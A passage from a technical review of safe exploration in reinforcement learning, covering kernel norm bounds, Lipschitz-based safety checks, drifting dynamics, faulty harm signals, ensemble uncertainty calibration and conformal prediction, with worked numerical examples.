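The agent can compute $\|s\|$, but the last term depends on how the function behaves between the measurements. Finite data therefore give only a lower bound on the norm (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026, *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*).

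The choice of kernel matters too. With the kernel above, a bell-shaped bump of height 1 and width 1 has a norm of 1, and one of width 0.8 has a norm of 1.1. At width 0.7 the norm is infinite, so no value of $B$ is large enough. Researchers typically fit the length scale to the data and then hold it fixed when they compute the bounds, as *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) describes. The theorem treats the kernel as given, so it does not allow for error in the fitted length scale.

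Assumptions about noise can fail in a similar way. Vignola et al. and Wendl et al. both assume normally distributed noise in their proofs. If a strong gust hits a drone once in 1,000 steps on average, there is a 74% chance that 300 measurements will miss it, and the fitted noise level will then be too low.

A fully Bayesian method replaces the norm bound with a prior, which can also exclude the truth. Suppose a prior allows friction coefficients only between 0.5 and 0.9, and the robot drives onto ice with a coefficient of 0.1. The posterior concentrates near 0.5, the closest value allowed, and more data make it narrower. Scampicchio and colleagues describe an error bound for Gaussian processes that avoids the norm, but it requires the designer to know the distribution the true function is drawn from. A wrong prior isn't always dangerous. The weak prior in BridgeCross made the agent more cautious,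 but the designer can't count on that.

The best argument for the norm bound is that it requires only one number, whereas a prior requires a set of probabilities. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) points out that the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the function, as long as the function's norm stays within the bound. This is an advantage if the designer can justify the bound.

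### Can anyone know the norm?

Safe Bayesian optimisation tunes a few settings, such as the gains of a controller, by trying them on the real machine. Its best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, fits a Gaussian process to the measured performance and tries only settings whose performance should, with high confidence, stay above a safety threshold. SafeOpt does not model transitions, but its confidence band requires the same kind of norm bound as SafeMPC's. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) argue that at present nobody can establish such a bound, except in trivial cases.

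Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function whose norm they knew. In the runs with a computed multiplier, $\delta$ was 1%, which allows about 100 unsafe runs.

| Confidence multiplier | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Computed from the true norm | 0 |
| Computed from a norm of 2.5, which was too low | 1,338 |

These rates come from one function and could be very different for another. Still, the theorem's multiplier worked when the norm was right and failed when the norm was too low. The fixed multiplier of 2, which the SafeMPC experiments also used, did worst. In a separate test on 100 random functions, a band with this multiplier missed part of the true function in 27% of datasets on average. The test was demanding because the measurements came from only a quarter of the range the researchers checked.

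Mathematicians have many formulas for the norm. For some kernels, it is a kind of energy that gives more weight to rapid oscillations. Fiedler and colleagues found no way to use any of these formulas to turn ordinary engineering knowledge into a numerical upper bound. Choosing a very large number doesn't help much, because the band may become so wide that the algorithm stops exploring, and it is unclear what would count as very large. Tuning the number by trial and error would defeat the purpose, since safety must hold from the first trial.

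### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, replace the guess with an estimate that they update as data arrive. They generate 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, calculate their norms, and use roughly the 80th highest as the estimate of $B$. They prove that, with 99% confidence, this estimate has at least a 90% chance of being at least as large as the true norm. An earlier method, *PACSBO* (2024), also estimated the norm from data, but the 2025 paper adds a safety proof for the whole algorithm.

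Tokmak and colleagues' proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. They acknowledge that this is in effect a prior on the true function. Their method therefore replaces an unknown number with an unknown distribution. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low only twice. However, these functions were also random combinations of kernel bumps, so the test checked the calculation more than the assumption. The method also tuned a real pendulum's controller for 30 iterations without an unsafe trial.

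Wenzel and colleagues estimate a function's norm by taking measurements on finer and finer grids and extrapolating from how quickly the norm of the fitted function levels off. On test functions with known norms, their upper estimate was within 1% of the true value. They report that it was never too low, but their results include an estimate of 4.49873 for a true norm of 4.49880, so it is not a guaranteed bound. They describe the finite-data step as partly heuristic.

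The method also requires measurements that are noise-free, densely spaced and safe to take. Wenzel and colleagues used up to 6,561 points in two dimensions, and the same spacing in four dimensions would take 43 million. The method can work for a function that engineers can evaluate offline, such as the existing controller that the paper approximates. An agent exploring unknown dynamics can't collect such data safely.

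### A limit on slopes instead

Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), removes the norm from the safety check. It needs a limit $L$ on how fast performance changes with the settings, and a limit $E$ on the measurement error. After measuring performance $y$ at setting $x$, it permits another setting $x'$ if

$$y-E-L\,d(x,x')\ge h ,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the settings and $h$ is the safety threshold. If $y=5$, $E=0.2$, $L=2$ and $h=4$, every setting within a distance of 0.4 is safe. If the true slope limit is 4, only settings within 0.2 are certain to be safe.

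The Gaussian process now only helps to choose among permitted settings, so a bad kernel can waste trials but can't cause an unsafe one. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, safety is certain, with no failure probability $\delta$.

Finite data can't certify a slope limit or a norm. The force from the hidden magnet must rise from 0 to 1 over half a unit of distance, so its slope must reach at least 2 somewhere, and neither reading would reveal this. But a slope has physical units, and an engineer may know how quickly a force can change along an arm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving the limit from physics or an accurate simulation, and say that practitioners must judge case by case whether it holds. Estimating the limit from trials on the real machine would require those trials to be safe before the limit is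 known.

Slopes can also be steepest near unsafe settings. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its distance from equilibrium by a constant at every step. The system gradually settles if the constant is 0.9999 but moves away without limit if it is 1.0001. A tiny change in one setting has a huge effect on long-run performance, and a slope limit high enough to allow for that effect would permit hardly any exploration.

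*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, September 2026) applies a slope limit to an agent moving through a finite set of states. Its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, learns the reward and a safety value for each state. The transitions are deterministic and known in advance, so the results don't show whether a learned one-step model would be safe. The algorithm takes the slope limit, the Lipschitz constant $L$, as an input instead of estimating it. It estimates a state's safety value by averaging measurements within a distance $\lambda$, with an error bound of $L\lambda$ plus a noise term that shrinks with more data.

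The main gain is speed, because each update takes constant time, whereas Gaussian process updates slow down as data accumulate. Murali and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain, where slopes above 29 degrees counted as unsafe. It had no violations, compared with one for a Gaussian process method. The reported comparison of certified safe states, 1,979 against 674 for the Gaussian process method, is unreliable because the grid has only 1,600 cells.

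### The state must be complete and the dynamics fixed

Vignola and colleagues combine the transitions from all past episodes and treat them as measurements of one fixed function. Wendl and colleagues keep only the models that lie inside the confidence band of every episode so far, so their set of models can shrink but never grow. Murali and colleagues intersect their safety intervals in the same way. All three methods use the evidence efficiently as long as the world stays the same.

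Suppose a mobile robot brakes with its drive motor. When the motor is new, the robot decelerates at 5 m/s², and it measures this deceleration 1,000 times with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². The motor then wears, and the true deceleration drops to 4 m/s². The table shows the average estimate from all the data and from only the last 100 measurements.

| Measurements since the change | Estimate from all data | Estimate from the last 100 |
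|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.99 | 4.90 |
| 50 | 4.95 | 4.50 |
| 100 | 4.91 | 4.00 |
| 1,000 | 4.50 | 4.00 |

After 100 new measurements, the estimate from all the data is correct for neither the new motor nor the worn one, yet its posterior standard deviation is only 0.015. The true value is 60 standard deviations away. At 4 m/s, the agent predicts that it will stop in 1.63 metres but needs 2 metres. Bringing the true value back within five standard deviations of the estimate would take 159,000 measurements after the change.

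Discarding old data helps, but the agent is still overconfident while the window contains both old and new measurements. Discarding data also removes evidence about rare hazards. Even with no failures in a window of 100 trials, the 95% credible upper bound on the probability of failure is 2.9%. A designer could instead assume a maximum rate of wear and give older measurements wider error margins. That would make a new guarantee possible, but the maximum rate would be another constant to justify.

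The agent can also check its predictions against new measurements. In this example, the average of ten measurements after the change would differ from the old estimate by about six standard errors, so the agent could detect the problem quickly and switch to a cautious policy. This works for a large change that first appears during gentle braking, but it doesn't help if the motor fails during the first emergency stop.

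An unseen payload causes a different error, even if nothing wears out. Suppose the robot brakes at 6 m/s² when empty and 4 m/s² when loaded, it is loaded on half of its trips, and the recorded state doesn't include the load. A model with a mean of 5 m/s² and enough independent noise at each step can match the overall spread of single measurements, but the load stays the same throughout a trip, so the real errors are not independent. Over ten braking steps, the model gives a 2.4% chance that the average deceleration is below 4.3 m/s², while the true chance is 49%.

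The obvious remedy is a load sensor. Without one, the agent can include its last few transitions in the state. A single gentle braking test would usually reveal the load here, because the two decelerations differ by four times the noise. Including past transitions works only if the hidden condition has a noticeable effect before it becomes dangerous.

### Someone must supply a safe start

SafeMPC, the 2017 Lyapunov method, SOOPER, and Vignola and colleagues' algorithm all depend on a policy that is safe from the start. CoLSafe-MDP and LoSBO start from known safe states or settings.

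No learning algorithm can guarantee safe exploration without some prior knowledge. Suppose an agent has ten possible actions, only one of them is safe, and it has no information about which. Whatever rule it follows, at least one action has no more than a 10% chance of being chosen first. If that action is the safe one, the first step causes harm with a probability of at least 90%. A better algorithm can't improve this worst case, because the agent has no data yet. Doing nothing is also an action, and it may be the worst one for a drone in the air. Vignola and colleagues therefore describe safe exploration without prior knowledge as generally ill-posed.

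The knowledge needed for a safe start usually comes from recorded data or a simulator. Recorded data come from people or machines that have already taken the risk, or from a policy already known to be safe. A simulator avoids that risk, but the designer must know how far it can differ from reality. Wendl and colleagues, in one version of their assumption, allow the true dynamics to differ from the simulator by at most a known amount. The safe start then depends on the first premise, since someone must know a bound on the model's error.

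Experiments often begin with a policy that is already safe. Tokmak and colleagues trained policies in simulators and then changed the environments, for example by adding wind to a moon-landing task. The original policies were no longer optimal but remained safe. This is a sensible way to test how an algorithm behaves once it has a safe starting policy, but a real change could also make that policy unsafe. For example, a warehouse robot that switches off its motor as a backup may be safe on a simulator's flat floors but roll away on a real ramp.

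A starting policy doesn't have to perform well, however, and people can supervise it while it builds up a record. By the earlier calculation, 298 harmless episodes support a 1% bound on the hazard per episode. SOOPER then uses such a policy to protect a more ambitious one. Before each action $a$ in state $s$, it checks whether

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q(s,a)<d .$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far, $d$ is the budget, and $Q(s,a)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the safe policy. Suppose there is no discounting, the budget is 10, and the agent has used 6. It may take an action with an estimated further cost of 3, but it switches to the safe policy if the estimate is 5.

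The supervised record covers only situations in which the safe policy has run. The learning agent may hand control to the safe policy in a new situation, such as a bend taken at twice the usual speed. $Q$ accounts for such situations through the learned model, so the agent again depends on that model's error bounds.

### The agent must recognise harm

SafeMPC takes the list of forbidden states as given, while Vignola et al. and Wendl et al. take the cost function as given. SafeOpt and CoLSafe-MDP measure safety as they go, but they assume that the measurement errors average to zero.

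A one-step model can miss harm that appears late, or attribute it to the wrong action. Suppose every hard stop has a 5% chance of cracking a part, and a crack becomes visible only 100 steps later. An agent that brakes hard on each of its first 100 steps observes no damage. With a uniform prior, its 95% credible upper bound on the chance of a crack per hard stop is 2.9%, although there is a 99.4% chance that at least one stop has already caused a crack. If the agent then switches to gentle braking, it may attribute the cracks that appear to the gentle stops.

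A sensor that detects damage early would keep the agent from recording a harmful action as safe before the damage appears. Without one, the agent can wait out the delay before recording each trial, but this works only if the designer knows the longest possible delay. The agent also has to wait before repeating the action, or it could keep causing damage that it can't yet see.

A wrong harm signal is harder to correct. If a collision sensor misses a fixed 20% of collisions at random, the agent can divide the recorded rate by 0.8. But if the sensor never detects collisions with glass doors, more data only strengthen the agent's belief that driving into them is harmless. The same problem arises with the 29-degree slope limit on Mars if the slope sensor always reads 4 degrees too low. A 32-degree slope then reads as 28, and repeated measurements make the agent more certain that it is safe.

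LoSBO handles this constant error better, because its limit $E$ covers any error up to that size, even if the errors don't average out. With $E$ set to at least 4 degrees, its safety check would remain valid. But the check would also reject some safe slopes, and the designer would still have to know how large the sensor's error can be.

Errors in the signal also affect the switch to a backup policy. In the SOOPER example, suppose the sensor records only half of the cost. When the agent has used its entire budget of 10, it has recorded only 5. If it expects the next action and the safe policy to add 3, it calculates a total of 8 and continues without switching.

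A designer who is uncertain about harm can keep several plausible cost functions and require a policy to stay within budget under all of them. This protects people only against harms that at least one of the functions includes. If a delivery robot's cost functions include collisions but not blocked fire exits, the robot can park in front of an exit every day without using any of its budget.

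## When the learned uncertainty is wrong

An agent with a complete state and a correct cost function can still be unsafe if it misjudges how uncertain its model is. A Gaussian process has an exact formula for the posterior standard deviation $\sigma$, but the computation grows with the cube of the number of data points. Researchers therefore usually switch to neural networks when a problem has many state variables or uses camera images. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network, so $\sigma$ becomes an approximation.

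### Replacing the exact posterior

Bayes' rule would require a probability distribution over all the network's weights, of which there may be millions. A variational approximation uses the closest distribution from a simpler family, often one in which the weights are independent and normally distributed. Ignoring the correlations between weights usually makes the distribution too narrow. For example, if two weights each have a true standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the usual method gives each a standard deviation of 0.44.

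Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units for each prediction, and the spread of repeated predictions is used as $\sigma$. Deep PILCO, described earlier, samples its networks this way. The spread depends on the dropout rate, which the designer must tune. In a model with one weight and a fixed rate of 10%, the spread is always a third of the average prediction, no matter how much data the agent has.

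Most recent safe exploration methods for large problems use an ensemble, which is a set of networks that each learn the same task. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes the standard version. Network $m$ takes a state and an action and predicts a normal distribution for the next state, with mean $\mu_m$ and variance $v_m$. It trains on its own bootstrap sample, drawn from the data with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the transitions. The networks usually also start from different random weights. If $y$ is the observed next state, each network minimises the average of

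$$\frac{(y-\mu_m)^2}{2v_m}+\frac12\ln v_m .$$

A larger $v_m$ reduces the penalty for errors but increases the second term, so the best $v_m$ is the average squared error. For $M$ networks with average prediction $\bar\mu$, the total variance is

$$\frac1M\sum_m v_m+\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

The first term estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the square root of the second is the epistemic uncertainty $\sigma$. If five networks predict positions of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, $\sigma$ is 0.14.

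*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) treats the networks as samples from a posterior and judges a policy by its cost in the worst one. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to verify that the true dynamics are among the plausible models. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) comes closer to Bayes' rule by training 100 networks separately and keeping a probability distribution over them, but reweighting the networks can't correct a mistake that all 100 make.

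### Networks can agree and be wrong

Suppose five networks learn how far a robot travels when it brakes, from data at speeds up to 3 m/s. The true distance is $v^2/10$ metres, or 0.9 metres at 3 m/s. Many networks are piecewise linear, so beyond the data they continue in a straight line. At 6 m/s they would predict about 2.7 metres, but the robot needs 3.6. If the standard deviation of their slopes is 0.02, $\sigma$ is only 0.06 metres, and the true distance is 15 standard deviations from the prediction.

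The networks agree here because they share a structure and a dataset, so their agreement is not evidence about the dynamics at the missing speeds. A Gaussian process with the kernel used earlier would return to its prior uncertainty far from the data, but nothing makes an ensemble do so. There is also no guarantee that any of the networks is close to the true dynamics, as Vignola and colleagues point out about the neural version of their method.

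### Calibration depends on the policy

A designer can test $\sigma$ by checking how often the ranges it implies contain the observed next state, but the result is an average over the states in the test data. Suppose the nominal 95% ranges contain the next state 97% of the time in familiar states and 50% of the time in unfamiliar ones. If 4% of the old policy's transitions are in unfamiliar states, overall coverage is 95.1%, so the model looks well calibrated. Under a new policy that spends half its time in unfamiliar states, coverage falls to 73.5%, even with the same model and environment.

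$\sigma$ can also be too small before the policy changes. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested a released model of a four-legged robot on ten 20-second recordings of a single gait. The model, RWM-U, has an ensemble of five networks, and its designers use the networks' disagreement to penalise uncertain actions during policy training. Over the first 100 predicted steps (two seconds), the disagreement ranked errors well (rank correlation 0.90), but only 4.6% of errors were within one $\sigma$, compared with 68% for a calibrated normal distribution.

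One reason is that the released code feeds the average prediction back into every network, so their paths can't drift apart. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%. The networks also share a recurrent part and can differ only in how they use its output. Each network also predicts its own variance $v$, but the training loss is lowest when $v$ is zero, however noisy the data are. This is because the code draws a prediction from $\mathcal N(\mu,v)$ and minimises its squared error, whose expected value is $(y-\mu)^2+v$.

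The release doesn't list the data used to train the networks, so that data may include some or all of the test recordings. Singh trained a model on eight of the recordings, and its one-step error was 0.075 on those eight and 0.12 on the other two, even though the robot and gait were the same.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied predictions that start from unfamiliar states. They used a recurrent state space model, which predicts a compressed internal state, typically learned from images. They trained it five times on each of four simulated control tasks and used five additional networks to measure disagreement along simulated paths of 50 steps. Paths from unfamiliar starting points often drifted towards familiar internal states, where the networks agreed. As a result, $\sigma$ fell even though the predictions had moved away from what the real system would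 do.

An ordinary ensemble, which predicted measured positions and speeds, became unstable when started from unfamiliar states, and its members disagreed strongly, so its $\sigma$ was a useful warning. The same measure of uncertainty thus behaved very differently in the two kinds of model. Berger and colleagues describe their maps of these paths as observations rather than definitive findings, because the analysis was qualitative and used only the best training run for each task.

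### Optimisation favours the model's mistakes

Policy search makes these errors more dangerous because it does not choose states at random. *RENEW* (2026) defines model exploitation as finding transitions that the model predicts wrongly and using them to get high predicted returns that don't occur in reality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that such exploitation can make a slightly wrong model dangerously wrong.

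Suppose the optimiser evaluates 1,000 candidate policies, and each has a 1% chance of being both dangerous and wrongly accepted by the safety check. If the errors are independent, about ten dangerous policies pass, and the chance that none does is 0.004%. If 200 safe policies also pass, a policy chosen at random from the 210 has a 4.8% chance of being dangerous.

However, the optimiser chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward, and a model that fails to predict a hazard often overestimates reward too. For instance, it may predict that a fast shortcut carries no penalty. If predicted rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for both safe and dangerous policies, but average 2 higher for the dangerous ones, the optimiser picks a dangerous policy about 87% of the time.

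In practice, similar policies tend to share errors. If all 1,000 candidates cross the same patch of ice, the check might wrongly accept all of them with probability 1% and none otherwise. The expected number of wrong acceptances is still ten, but 99% of the time no dangerous policy passes. SafeMPC's theorem avoids the selection problem because its probability guarantee covers every plan at once, but an ensemble's $\sigma$ provides no such guarantee. If we instead add up the separate error rates, each policy's rate must be 0.001% to keep the total chance of a wrong acceptance below 1%.

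*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that an accurate model can still reverse the true ranking of policies, so low average prediction error doesn't prevent exploitation. Suppose a safe route earns 80, while a risky one earns 100 if the robot survives 100 steps and nothing otherwise. If the true hazard is 0.5% per step, the risky route is worth 61 on average. If the model's hazard estimate is 0.1%, the risky route's estimated value is 90 and it ranks above the safe one, although the one-step error is only 0.4 percentage points.

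The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Berger and colleagues found that their model could overestimate returns when its predictions were drawn toward familiar states that were also rewarding. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns when swinging up a two-link pendulum, and suggests that a short planning horizon and replanning at every step kept the differences small. That test covered one task, with three random seeds and ten episodes per seed, and it measured reward, so it provides little evidence about rare accidents.

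### Accurate steps, inaccurate paths

Singh also compared two ways of training the robot model. One trains it to predict each next state from a recorded state, and the other trains it on its own chained predictions. Singh trained both versions in five rounds, holding out two recordings each time, so every recording served as test data once.

Over 368 steps, or about seven seconds, the version trained on single steps had 5.9 times the error of the other version and did worse on all ten recordings. At one step it was slightly better on average, but it did better on only six of the ten.

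*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) found a similar reversal in planning. It compared three saved versions of a model whose one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. On the more distant goals, planning with the two most accurate versions did worse than taking random actions, and the version with the lowest one-step error did worst of the three. The comparison was small and covered only one task, but *SmallWorlds* (2025) also reports a model with low short-term error whose error grew exponentially over longer predictions.

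Errors in the predicted probability of rare harm are even harder to detect in the training loss. Suppose the true hazard is 0.1% per step and the model predicts 0.01%. This raises the average log loss by only 0.0014 per step, about as much as overstating the standard deviation of ordinary sensor noise by 4%. But over 1,000 steps, the model predicts a 9.5% chance of harm when the true chance is 63%.

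### Recalibration and conformal prediction

Recalibration compares $\sigma$ with the errors on held-out data and rescales it until the ranges contain the true values as often as they should. This corrects a $\sigma$ that is too small on past data. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), Wendl and colleagues, and *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) all suggest recalibration for neural networks. But their theorems require the true dynamics to lie inside the band at every input and in every episode. Ranges that contain 95% of past transitions would still miss an average of five steps in a 100-step episode.

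Singh rescaled $\sigma$ separately for each prediction length, choosing each factor on nine recordings and testing it on the tenth. This restored coverage at one $\sigma$ but not at two. Rescaling changes a distribution's width but not its shape, and safety limits usually depend on the tails.

Conformal prediction chooses the factor $q$ to guarantee a chosen level of coverage. The designer computes $|y-\mu|/\sigma$ for $n$ held-out transitions. For 95% coverage with $n=99$, $q$ is the 95th smallest value. A new transition then falls within $\mu\pm q\sigma$ with probability at least 95%, even if the networks are poor. The guarantee requires the old and new transitions to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint probability.

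A new policy breaks this condition. In the earlier example, the share of unfamiliar states rose from 4% to 50%. That shift can reduce coverage by up to 46 percentage points, so a band with 95% coverage on the old data is guaranteed only 49% on the new data. Giving more weight to the kinds of transitions the new policy makes more often can restore coverage, but only in states the old policy also visited.

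Applying the method to whole episodes addresses errors that build up along a path, but leaves far fewer data points. Ten episodes can support at most 91% coverage, and 99% coverage requires at least 99 episodes. The coverage still applies only to the policy that produced the episodes. If the optimiser then searches for policies that look safe under the calibrated band, the selection problem returns.

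### Larger ensembles and shorter rollouts

Making the networks' errors more independent helps more than adding networks. Suppose each network's error has a standard deviation of 1 and every pair of errors has the same correlation.

| Ensemble | Typical disagreement $\sigma$ | Typical error of the average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 networks, correlation 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 100 networks, correlation 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
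| 5 networks, correlation 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

When errors are highly correlated, even an ensemble of 100 networks estimates about half the true error. Diversity among the networks also makes them harder for a policy to exploit, because every network must predict that the policy is safe. If each of five networks had an independent 10% chance of missing a hazard, all five would miss it once in 100,000 cases. But if the old policy never encountered the hazard, all five may miss it together, and coverage then fails in the new states.

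Short simulated rollouts limit the build-up of error because the agent simulates only a few steps from one recorded state before starting again from another. *Calibration-risk routing for controlled world-model adaptation* (2026) describes this as a standard precaution, but warns that policy optimisation can exploit errors that were rare in the data used to fit the model. The recorded states come from earlier policies, so short rollouts may never reach the states a new policy would visit most often. They also miss harm that takes many steps to appear.

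### When $\sigma$ is too large

A designer who distrusts $\sigma$ can multiply it by a larger factor $\beta$, but this can stop the agent from collecting the data that would reduce $\sigma$. Suppose a robot has tested speeds up to 3 m/s and wants to reach 6 m/s. The predicted cost is 0.2 at every speed, and the limit is 1. The uncertainty $\sigma$ is 0.05 at tested speeds and rises by 0.5 for each m/s above the tested range. The robot may try a speed only if the predicted cost plus $\beta\sigma$ is at most 1, and each trial extends the tested range.

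| Multiplier $\beta$ | Largest increase per trial | Trials to reach 6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 m/s | 5 |
| 10 | 0.06 m/s | 50 |
| 16 | 0 | Never |

At a multiplier of 16, the robot stays at 3 m/s even if 6 m/s is safe. It still has no accidents, so you can't see the problem from the safety results alone. This resembles the bridge experiment, where an agent kept choosing the one action it had already tried.

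An exploration bonus can direct the agent towards informative actions that the safety check still permits. Wendl and colleagues found that too small a bonus kept the safe region from growing. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) keeps the deployed policy cautious and chooses separately where to collect data to improve the model. This works only if some informative action passes the safety check. When none does, as with the multiplier of 16, the evidence has to come from a source other than the agent's exploration, such as a simulator or a supervised trial.
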